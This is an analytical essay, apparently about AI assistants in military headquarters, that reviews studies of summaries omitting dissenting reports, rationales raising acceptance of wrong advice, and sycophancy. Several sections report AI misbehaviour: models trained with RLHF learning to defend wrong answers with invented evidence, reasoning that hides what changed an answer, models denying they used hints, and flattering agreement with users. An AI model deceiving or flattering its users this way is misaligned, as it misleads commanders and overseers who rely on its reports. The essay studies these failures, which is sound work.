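Giving the model everything would avoid this problem. Two hundred reports of 500 words each come to roughly 130,000 tokens, and some current models accept a million. But models use long inputs unevenly. Liu and colleagues made this widely known with *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which they placed a document containing the answer to a question at different positions among irrelevant documents. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts that accuracy was worst when the document was in the middle, and that no model did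 equally well at every position.

Later tests had mixed results. In *HELMET* (2024), models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and with long inputs they often recalled the middle better than the start. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the older pattern again in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers. All three were least accurate when the key sentence was near the middle, even in inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. A staff therefore can't rely on a rule such as "put the important reports first", and to follow one it would already have to know which reports were important.

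Accuracy also falls as the input grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens. GPT-5.2's average score for retrieving information was 88 out of 100 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but 47 on inputs of up to a million. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5% of its overall score, so the decline depends heavily on the model. *LEAPS* (2026), which tested newer models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, still found room for improvement on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens.

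Most of these tests ask the model a question that tells it what to look for, which a request to "summarize the last 24 hours" doesn't do. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well on long inputs but scored much lower when the task was harder. Deciding which of 200 reports a commander needs is surely harder than finding a named fact, so the published scores probably overstate how well the models summarize. *ATLAS* can't confirm this, because Huang and colleagues left out open-ended summaries, which they had no reliable way to score.

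### Losing the minority and the caveats

A model can also include a report but lose its point by blending it into what most other reports say. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten public questions and had 18 models summarize them. The summaries tended to underrepresent minority views, and the order of the opinions also affected the result. The researchers scored the summaries with a small model of their own, whose ratings correlated with people's at only about 0.48. That was much better than the large models they tried as judges, but it leaves the size of the bias uncertain.

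Opinions also differ from sightings. If five patrols independently saw no trucks and one saw some, the five are more likely to be right, so a summary can reasonably favor their reports. Favoring them becomes a problem when all five reports repeat one source, or when the sixth would change the plan if it were true.

Caveats are easy to lose because a sentence usually still reads well without them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers and abstracts. They looked for summaries that broadened the original conclusions, for example by turning a result about the patients in a trial into a statement about patients in general. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of a diabetes drug beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA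 3.3's summary called the drug effective and safe for such patients but omitted the doses and the 26 weeks.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries by human experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. They describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds aren't probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 76%, which is less than twice as many. The coding was also strict, since a change from "reduced" to "reduces" counted as broadening. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals in how broad their conclusions were.

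NATO forces use a system that grades intelligence reports with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. A report graded C3 comes from a fairly reliable source and is possibly true. If a model merges it with two others into "the bridge is mined", the sentence has no natural place for three different grades, and the commander reads a possibility as a fact. Peters and Chin-Yee studied summaries of scientific research, so their numbers don't measure how often this happens in a headquarters.

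### Counting omissions in medical notes

Medicine has better counts of what summaries leave out, because doctors can compare a note with a transcript of the consultation. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments on the same 25 transcripts, run mostly to see how different prompts and steps changed the notes that GPT-4 wrote. Two doctors reviewed each note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

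| | Omissions | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors checked | 49,590 transcript sentences | 12,999 note sentences |
| Errors | 1,712 (3.45%) | 191 (1.47%) |
| Major errors | 286 | 84 |
| Errors per note | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The two percentages have different bases, so the counts per note are a fairer comparison. There were about nine omissions for every fabrication. Asgari and colleagues stress that a single fabrication is more likely to harm patients than a single omission, since 44% of fabrications were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications, so a hospital that checked only for invented facts would miss most of the major errors.

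Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of four omissions in notes written by people, about the same as the model's 3.8, although the two studies may have counted differently. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also found relevant omissions in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits, and rated the potential for harm from individual errors as low on average.

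All of these models are now old, and a newer one may omit less. The bigger difference is that a doctor who approves a note was in the room with the patient and may remember an allergy it omits, while a commander who was not on the patrol has no such memory to check a summary against.

### Three dissenting reports out of 200

Suppose a brigade receives 200 reports in a day. Of these, 197 fit the view that the enemy is withdrawing, and three contradict it. The assistant bases its summary on 20 reports. If it picked them at random, the chance that none of the three would be among them is

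(180 × 179 × 178) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 73%

To get the chance of missing all three below 5%, the assistant would have to use 126 of the 200.

A real assistant does not choose reports at random, and the study of public opinions suggests that models favor typical ones. If a dissenting report is half as likely as a typical one to be chosen at each pick, the chance of losing all three rises to about 85%. If it is one-fifth as likely, the chance is about 94%. A bias toward unusual reports would lower the chance, to about 21% if a dissenting report were five times as likely to be chosen as a typical one.

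Even a summary that gave every view its exact share would be inadequate. Three reports out of 200 are 1.5%, or about an eighth of a sentence in an eight-sentence summary. Proportional coverage makes sense for public opinion, but a staff needs to know about the three reports because of what they would mean if they were right.

The numbers also determine how much a silent summary should reassure the commander. Let p be the chance, before he reads it, that reports of an enemy buildup exist, and r the chance that the summary mentions them if they do. Once he has read a summary without them, the chance that they exist is

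p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

With p at 20% and r at 90%, that is about 2%. With r at 27%, as in the random selection, it is still 15%, so he has learned very little from the summary. Testers can measure the corresponding rate for a radar console, but few staffs will know r for their assistant. A fluent summary makes it easy to assume r is high.

### The missing warning about Minab

Sometimes a warning is lost before any model could use it. On February 28, 2026, a US missile struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The database that US forces use to develop targets listed the site as a naval facility. People familiar with the Pentagon's investigation said that an analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in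 2019, but in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the entry.

The analyst's remark was not in the target database, so even a model that summarized the database perfectly would have repeated the mistake. A link between the two systems might have helped.

SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* retells a CNN story that other warnings did reach the people who chose the targets. According to CNN, the Pentagon's targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated, and senior commanders approved strikes anyway to save time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. These reports are compatible with the story of the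 unlinked tool, since a flag that a record is old is much less alarming than a note that the building has changed.

Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that some personnel at Central Command expected Maven to identify old or conflicting intelligence, and that it did not do so before the strike. If so, they made a classic omission error by taking the absence of a warning to mean that someone had checked the intelligence. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Its account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, unless the flags appeared somewhere these people weren't looking. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, and by July the Pentagon had not published its findings.

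### What can a staff do about it?

The easiest aid to provide is a list of the reports that the model did not receive. Ordinary software can produce it from the search results, so it can't contain a fabrication. In the brigade's case, the list would have 340 entries, including the patrol log. Few officers would read all of them, but one who was worried about the river could look for patrols in that area. The list can't show which of the 60 reports that the model did receive were left out of the summary.

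A staff can also **ask the model for dissent**, for example with "list every report that conflicts with this summary". Whether this works probably depends on the wording. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of an overly broad conclusion nearly doubled, and the share of DeepSeek's summaries of medical abstracts with such conclusions rose from 46% to 87%. Asgari and colleagues had more success with specific rules, such as keeping all quantities and including every important negative finding. Major omissions fell from 61 to none over four versions of one prompt. But they were improving prompts for their own product and tested each version on the same 25 transcripts, so the final prompt may work less well on new ones.

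Asking a model specifically for conflicting reports is therefore more promising than asking it in general terms to be accurate, though neither study tested such a request. A model that has to name a conflicting report may, however, present a trivial difference as a conflict, and after a week of those the officer will stop reading them.

**Extracting before summarizing** means having the model list the facts in the reports and then write the summary from that list. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think this helps. It tested three fairly small models, which used evidence much less well as the surrounding text grew longer. Two of them, from the Qwen family, recovered nearly all of the loss when given the evidence in compact form. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026)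 notes that an extraction step can help larger models cover minority opinions, but helps smaller ones less reliably.

Asgari and colleagues tried extraction and found that major omissions rose from 24 to 47, and major fabrications from 4 to 25, compared with a structured prompt alone. One likely reason is that the second step cannot restore what the first step dropped. If each step keeps 90% of the important facts, only 81% reach the summary. Extraction is more attractive when the model handles each report separately, because each input is short and the officer can check a line of the list against one report. It is therefore worth testing on a staff's own reporting before adopting it, since one experiment with GPT-4 can't establish how current models would perform.

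The last option is to **sample the unsummarized reports**. Suppose that, in the example with 200 reports, the three dissenting ones are among the 180 left out of the summary. An officer who reads 20 of the 180 at random has a 30% chance of finding at least one of the three, and would have to read 114 for a 95% chance. He would do better to choose reports from the places and sources where signs that the plan was wrong would appear first.

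Random samples and tests with planted facts are more useful for measuring the assistant over time. If the officer reads 20 leftover reports a day for 30 days and finds six that belonged in the briefing, the estimated rate is 1%, or about two missed reports a day. With only six finds, the true figure could be anywhere from less than one a day to about four, but even this rough estimate would give the commander some idea of how much to infer when a summary doesn't mention something.

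## Does a written rationale make people accept wrong advice?

In most of the experiments described here, a written rationale makes people accept more wrong advice, though it usually makes them accept more right advice too. At the invented brigade headquarters, the assistant recommended reinforcing the northern road and gave its reasons. Those reasons could help the officer find a mistake, for instance if they mention a bridge he knows has collapsed. They could also make him more likely to follow the recommendation whether it is right or wrong, or lead him to abandon a correct view he already held.

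### Why average accuracy is a poor measure

Appropriate reliance means accepting an aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Many studies instead emphasize how often the final decision is correct, which can stay the same even when people accept far more wrong advice.

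In the hypothetical case below, an assistant makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Anyone who rejects a recommendation does the opposite.

| | Recommendation only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct decisions | 76 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

If q is the share of advice that is right, a the acceptance of right advice and b the acceptance of wrong advice, the share of correct decisions is

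q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

With q at 80%, a rise of 10 points in a cancels a rise of 40 points in b. With q at 95%, a rise of about two points in a is enough to cancel the same rise in b. So the more reliable the assistant is, the less the average reflects what people do when the assistant is wrong.

In the table, the rationale leads people to accept eight good plans and eight bad ones that they would otherwise have rejected. If accepting a bad plan does more harm than rejecting a good one, the staff is worse off with the rationale, even though it makes the same number of correct decisions.

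### Reasons that raise acceptance either way

An older set of experiments, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), shows this pattern with real people. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

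In the review tasks, the explanations were highlighted words. The explanations for the law questions were prose arguments of at most two sentences, which are closer to a staff assistant's output. The researchers took the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and shortened them. When the AI chose a wrong answer, participants read an argument for it that one of the researchers had written in the same style.

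Explanations didn't significantly improve average accuracy in any of the tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% with highlighting that supported the AI's answer. For both beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved people's performance by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were easy to spot.

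Few people used the arguments to check the AI. Among participants who answered law questions and whose comments the researchers analyzed, only 2% described doing so. Checking a logical argument takes effort, and someone who understands the question well enough to find a flaw in the argument hardly needs the AI.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar result with text from language models. Their 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident in their own answers and less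 likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might help an officer discover a mistake.

Sources worked better than explanations. They increased reliance on right answers by less, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding that even random citations raise trust in a chatbot, because trust is a general feeling about an answer, while Kim and colleagues separately counted how often people relied on right and wrong answers. Their sources also came from real systems and could contain information that contradicted the answer, so opening one could help a person catch an error in a way that opening a random link could not.

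People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so in these cases the rationale did help readers find an error. The evidence is thin because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The contradictions arose naturally, so those three questions may also have differed in other ways. A model that writes more coherently will give readers fewer such clues, even if its conclusions are no better.

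### Following the chatbot's answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026), researchers at the Wharton School, describe a more general habit of adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender." In three experiments with 1,372 participants in all, they gave people short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and a chatbot to consult if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

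Average accuracy would have hidden this. If those two effects stayed constant, a chatbot that was wrong on 60% of the puzzles would still raise the average score by a point.

According to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, the Wharton researchers found that users rely on the AI's judgment "even when they know it's wrong". Lower scores alone don't establish that users knew, because a person who gives the chatbot's wrong answer may not have noticed the mistake. The study also compared people with and without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot's reasons from the effect of its answers.

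The puzzles took minutes and had little at stake, unlike a brigade's plan. But Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users. A former senior military official told the outlet that the speed of deployment might be why.

### Arguments for false conclusions

An assistant asked to justify a wrong recommendation will usually produce an argument for it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested such arguments on 589 Americans. Each participant rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI and could then change the rating. One group saw only a label, "true" or "false". The other group also saw a reason supporting the label, written by GPT-3, an early language model. About half the feedback was wrong.

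The preprint *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) estimates that a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason had a smaller but still considerable effect, raising belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also report that people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. They had not planned that comparison, and the difference may partly reflect people's initial ratings. A reader who initially rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. The comparison between wrong labels with and without reasons doesn't have this problem.

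People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a headline believed false ones slightly more after a deceptive explanation. These ratings may measure overconfidence more than knowledge, but an officer's confidence in his own knowledge is still little reason to think he is protected.

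People did believe false headlines less, by about 0.35 points, when the stated reason did not support the conclusion. But an explanation can be logically valid and still rest on a false premise, and then a reader needs to check the facts. The researchers used only GPT-3's better explanations, so the experiment probably overstates how convincing that model was in ordinary use. Current models, however, write much better prose without any selection.

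Training a model on human preferences, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can make the problem worse because it rewards answers that persuade the raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to judge each answer a model gave to questions about long texts, and each program it wrote.

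After the training, people approved a larger share of the model's answers, but the model was no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. These were small models by today's standards. Newer training on problems with checkable answers should weaken the incentive to mislead, but it would do little for recommendations to a commander, which are harder to check.

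Models have since become very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The experiments didn't measure whether people accept wrong advice, and deciding to donate is different from judging a river crossing. Still, a commander can't assume that 20 years of listening to persuasive staff officers has prepared him for a model's arguments.

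### When more explanation did no harm

The best counter-evidence from intelligence professionals is in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers. Hood asked imagery analysts to count four-door sedans in four blurry satellite pictures. They also received a count presented as an AI's, which Hood had drawn at random from a range centered on the right answer. One group saw only the AI's preferred count, and the other saw the results of six statistical models, with scores showing which model fitted best.

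Analysts who saw the fuller output were off by an average of 3.9 cars, compared with 6.1 for the others. Their counts were not significantly closer to the AI's, so they did not appear to rely on it more. This suggests that more explanation can improve professionals' work without making them more likely to defer to the AI.

This result may not apply directly to a language model's rationale, because the explanation was a table of statistics that contained no argument. In the example Hood prints, the six models' counts ranged from 4 to 26, and an analyst who sees such disagreement would be wise to count the cars himself. The table may have helped by showing how uncertain the AI was, whereas a prose rationale tends to present a single conclusion. Only 47 of the 75 analysts finished, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate increase in reliance.

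Hood repeated the test with 124 current and former business analysts and editors, who looked for errors in texts, and again reports better accuracy and no greater reliance with the fuller output. But the monograph gives the same two averages, 3.30 and 3.90, for the number of errors and for how much people thought they relied on the AI. At least one pair is probably a copying mistake, so the first experiment is more reliable evidence. Professional status alone does not prevent people from accepting wrong advice, since physicians have followed wrong advice from language models in experiments.

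Explanations can also help when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help. In difficult mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve unaided, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the AI's answer easier to verify. A staff assistant's rationale could work the same way if it cited something the officer can look up in a minute, such as "patrol log 14 reports the northern bridge intact at 0340", rather than making a claim he can't look up, such as "the northern route offers greater operational flexibility".

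### Showing only some of the reasons

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, found that which reasons people see matters more than whether they see any. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. A statistical model advised them and was right 76% of the time about income and 62% about crime. GPT-4 then commented on each fact in the person's profile. It might write, for example, that ten years of education made a high income less likely.

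The first experiment had 134 participants for the income task and 150 for the crime task. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also read the comments, either one by one or all together. The comments made no significant difference to accuracy or to how often participants accepted right or wrong predictions. Each sample was split among three groups, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

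Li and colleagues then built software to choose the comments. It estimated what the participant would have decided alone, combined this with the statistical model's prediction to estimate the correct answer, and selected comments likely to move the participant toward that answer. When it rated the prediction as likely to be wrong, it mostly showed comments that contradicted it. In a second experiment, with 447 and 397 participants, people who saw the selected comments accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than any other group that had the model's advice. They also read fewer comments, but a further test with equal numbers of comments showed that the selection made the difference.

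The effect on accuracy was less consistent. For income predictions, people shown selected comments did significantly better than those shown only the prediction. For crime predictions, they did better than people shown the comments in other ways, but the paper lists no significant gain over the prediction alone.

This is weaker support for written rationales than it first appears. The software succeeded because it had a separate estimate of the right answer and used GPT-4's comments to steer people toward it. It learned to do this from hundreds of past decisions with known outcomes, and a brigade has no such record of its own courses of action. Li and colleagues warn that the same method could steer people toward any answer its operator wanted. An officer reading three well-chosen reasons cannot tell whether somebody chose them to correct his judgment or manipulate it.

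### Why the reasons may not be the model's reasons

Unlike a MYCIN explanation, a language model's rationale may not describe how the model arrived at its advice. If the model writes its recommendation first, it then generates reasons to fit that recommendation, so those reasons can't have caused it. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the answer also depends on everything else in the context window, including the wording of the question and any hint of what the officer wants, and the model need not mention those influences.

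*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what changed its answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. When they switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reader saw an argument about the subject but no sign that the hint had changed the answer.

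In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on ordinary questions without planted hints. They asked, for example, whether one thing was bigger than another, then swapped the two and asked again. Some models answered "yes" both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The researchers found this kind of contradiction in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The same Claude model did poorly on the test with hints, so a low rate on one kind of question does not guarantee a low rate on another.

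Asking the model directly may not reliably show what its recommendation depended on. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) reports that models denied using hints even when their answers showed that they had. An officer can learn more by changing the input. If the rationale cites a report that the northern bridge is intact, he can remove that report, run the request again and see whether the recommendation changes. He should do this several times, because the answer may vary even when the input stays the same. If the assistant still recommends the northern road every time, the recommendation probably did not depend on the bridge.

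A rationale that doesn't describe the model's computation can still be useful, because a sound argument from accurate reports is a good reason to reinforce the road. The officer has to judge the rationale only as an argument, without trusting it more because it seems to explain how the assistant works.

### Letting two models argue

A single rationale supports only one side, so a natural remedy is to have a second model argue for the other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The human judge couldn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

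Comparing debate with a single adviser is fairer, because the adviser also supplies information. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made that comparison with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), which used AI debaters, people judged COVID-19 claims about 10% more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser.

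Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often that adviser is wrong. If a staff's assistant is right 90% of the time, an officer who followed it blindly would do slightly better than the judges who were right 88% of the time after a debate. Because debate assigns each model a side, it hides the answer the model would have given on its own, which is valuable if the model is usually right. Debate is therefore most attractive for questions on which the assistant is unreliable, provided the staff can tell which those are.

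Bansal and colleagues had tried a modest version of this by showing people the argument for the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI was unsure. People then followed the AI less often on those questions, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve.

A headquarters would also lack two conditions that made the debates work in the experiments by Khan and colleagues: one of the two answers was always correct, and the debaters had the whole story. At the brigade, one model might argue for the northern road and another for the southern one, but both would work from the same 60 items, so neither argument would include the trucks with bridging equipment.

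## Does the assistant tell the commander what the commander already believes?

The assistant often tells the commander what he already believes, at least in part. Sycophancy, a model's drift toward the user's view, persists in the newest models. Suppose the commander of the invented brigade thinks the enemy is withdrawing, and his intelligence officer types, "The commander believes the enemy is pulling back. Does the overnight reporting support that?" The model works from the same 60 items as before, but the request now includes a hint about which answer would be welcome. An answer that shifts toward the commander's view does no direct harm when he is right, but when he is wrong, he may take it as independent support for his mistake.

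### How approval turns into agreement

Training on human preferences is the main suspected cause of a model's tendency to agree with its user, because a rater who can't check the facts may prefer the answer that matches what he or the user already thinks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) warned in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that such feedback can favor answers that match users' beliefs over truthful ones.

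Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that, of two otherwise equal answers, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. The developer's tuning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard mathematical treatment, perfect tuning multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by

1.5^(1/β)

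where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a model that started at even odds ends up choosing the agreeing answer about 58 times as often as the other one. Real training is messier, partly because raters also reward accuracy when they can recognize it.

Researchers can check this account using open models whose developers publish a series of saved versions from each stage of training. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested four such series. In all four, later training stages made the model more likely to endorse an option after the user expressed a preference for it. In OLMo 3.1 32B, stating a preference raised agreement by 19 percentage points before the stage that trains the model on preferred and rejected answers, and by 42 points after it.

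The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is probably a better target than thumbs-up ratings, but a commander could be satisfied for months with an assistant that agrees with him.

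### How much do models agree?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the broadest comparison between models and people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models requests for personal advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

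The 49% figure appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, since it matches the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit cases, where the models sided with the writer 51% of the time and the human figure was zero by design. For ordinary advice, where people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, a gap of 48 points would put the models at 87%.

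In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested how the phrasing of a request affects a model's response. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and rewrote each as ten assertions. Two models graded the responses of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a scale of 0 to 15 for agreement, flattery and similar behavior. Responses to assertions scored 24 percentage points higher than responses to questions. Assertions with "I am convinced" led to higher scores than those with "I believe", which led to higher scores than plain statements.

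The 24-point gap is a difference in graded scores, not in how often the models agreed. If the 24 points are a percentage of the whole scale, the gap is about 3.6 points out of 15. The median score was only 1, and the choice of grader affected the scores more than the topic did. Some of the gap also comes from the comparison itself, because a plain question reveals no view for the model to cater to.

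Parikh has the most recent figures, covering 106 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions between two reasonable options, such as names for a cat. The models said yes 24 percentage points more often when the user had already settled on the option than when the user only asked about it. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. The figure matches the one in *Ask Don't Tell* only by coincidence, since Parikh's is a rate of agreement.

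In five of six model families, recent versions tended to answer yes less often when the user ended with "right?" than when he asked a neutral question. But the same models answered yes more often when the user plainly stated his preference. Compared with the neutral question, GPT-5.6-Luna answered yes 28 points less often to "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had made up his mind.

Nearly all the models also agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", so a commander who softens his view to invite criticism may get less of it. Part of this effect is reasonable, because it is easier to agree that an option may be better than that it is better. Dubois and colleagues found that certainty increases sycophancy, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies used different phrases and measures. In both, models agreed more when the user stated a view plainly than when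 the user asked a neutral question.

These decisions about cats and couples had no correct answers, so the experiments show that models move toward the user's view but not how often this leads to a mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests by Wang and colleagues that used questions with correct answers. When the user made a remark such as "I believe the answer is X" and X was wrong, models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Those tests date from 2025, and current models may do better.

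Dubois and colleagues varied how certain the user sounded, and Parikh varied the wording, but neither varied the user's rank. In their test of written reasoning, Chen, Benton and colleagues planted hints that included a Stanford professor's opinion. The result suggests that a model can follow an authority, but it doesn't show whether a model would agree more readily with a general than with a captain. A headquarters would need to know whether rank has this effect, because its documents are full of ranks and signatures.

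### More confident but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths of Princeton tested how an agreeable chatbot affects its user's beliefs. Their 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a narrower guess, such as "each number is two higher than the last", is tempting. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1-Chat gave them another example that fitted the rule.

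| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved as it normally does | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Chose examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. About 16% of the group with random numbers left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but too few people left to explain such a large difference. A bigger limitation is that the task was a five-minute puzzle with nothing at stake.

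The mathematical argument behind the experiment doesn't require the user to be biased. Suppose a person has seen some evidence d₀ and holds a guess h\* with probability p(h\* | d₀). The chatbot then supplies a new example d₁ that it draws from what the guess predicts instead of from the world. If the person treats the example as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the average belief in any hypothesis h afterwards is

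E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

On average, users' beliefs don't move toward the truth. But a user who keeps the same guess and keeps receiving examples that fit it becomes steadily more certain, whether the guess is right or wrong.

The same thing can happen at the brigade even if every statement is true. Suppose the commander is 60% sure that the enemy is withdrawing and thinks that otherwise it is regrouping. Trucks would be heading away from the front in 80% of sightings if the enemy were withdrawing, and in 50% if it were regrouping. If the assistant shows him five independent sightings of trucks heading away, he should become 94% sure that the enemy is withdrawing, provided they are a fair sample. But if the assistant found five more sightings, of trucks heading toward the front, and left them out, all ten together should have made him only 14% sure. A citation check would find nothing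 wrong with the briefing, because the five sightings it included are real.

### What is the assistant's agreement worth?

How much an assistant's agreement should reassure the commander depends on how often it agrees with him when he is wrong. Let p be his confidence beforehand, a the chance that the assistant agrees if he is right, and b the chance that it agrees if he is wrong. After it agrees, the chance that he is right is

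p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

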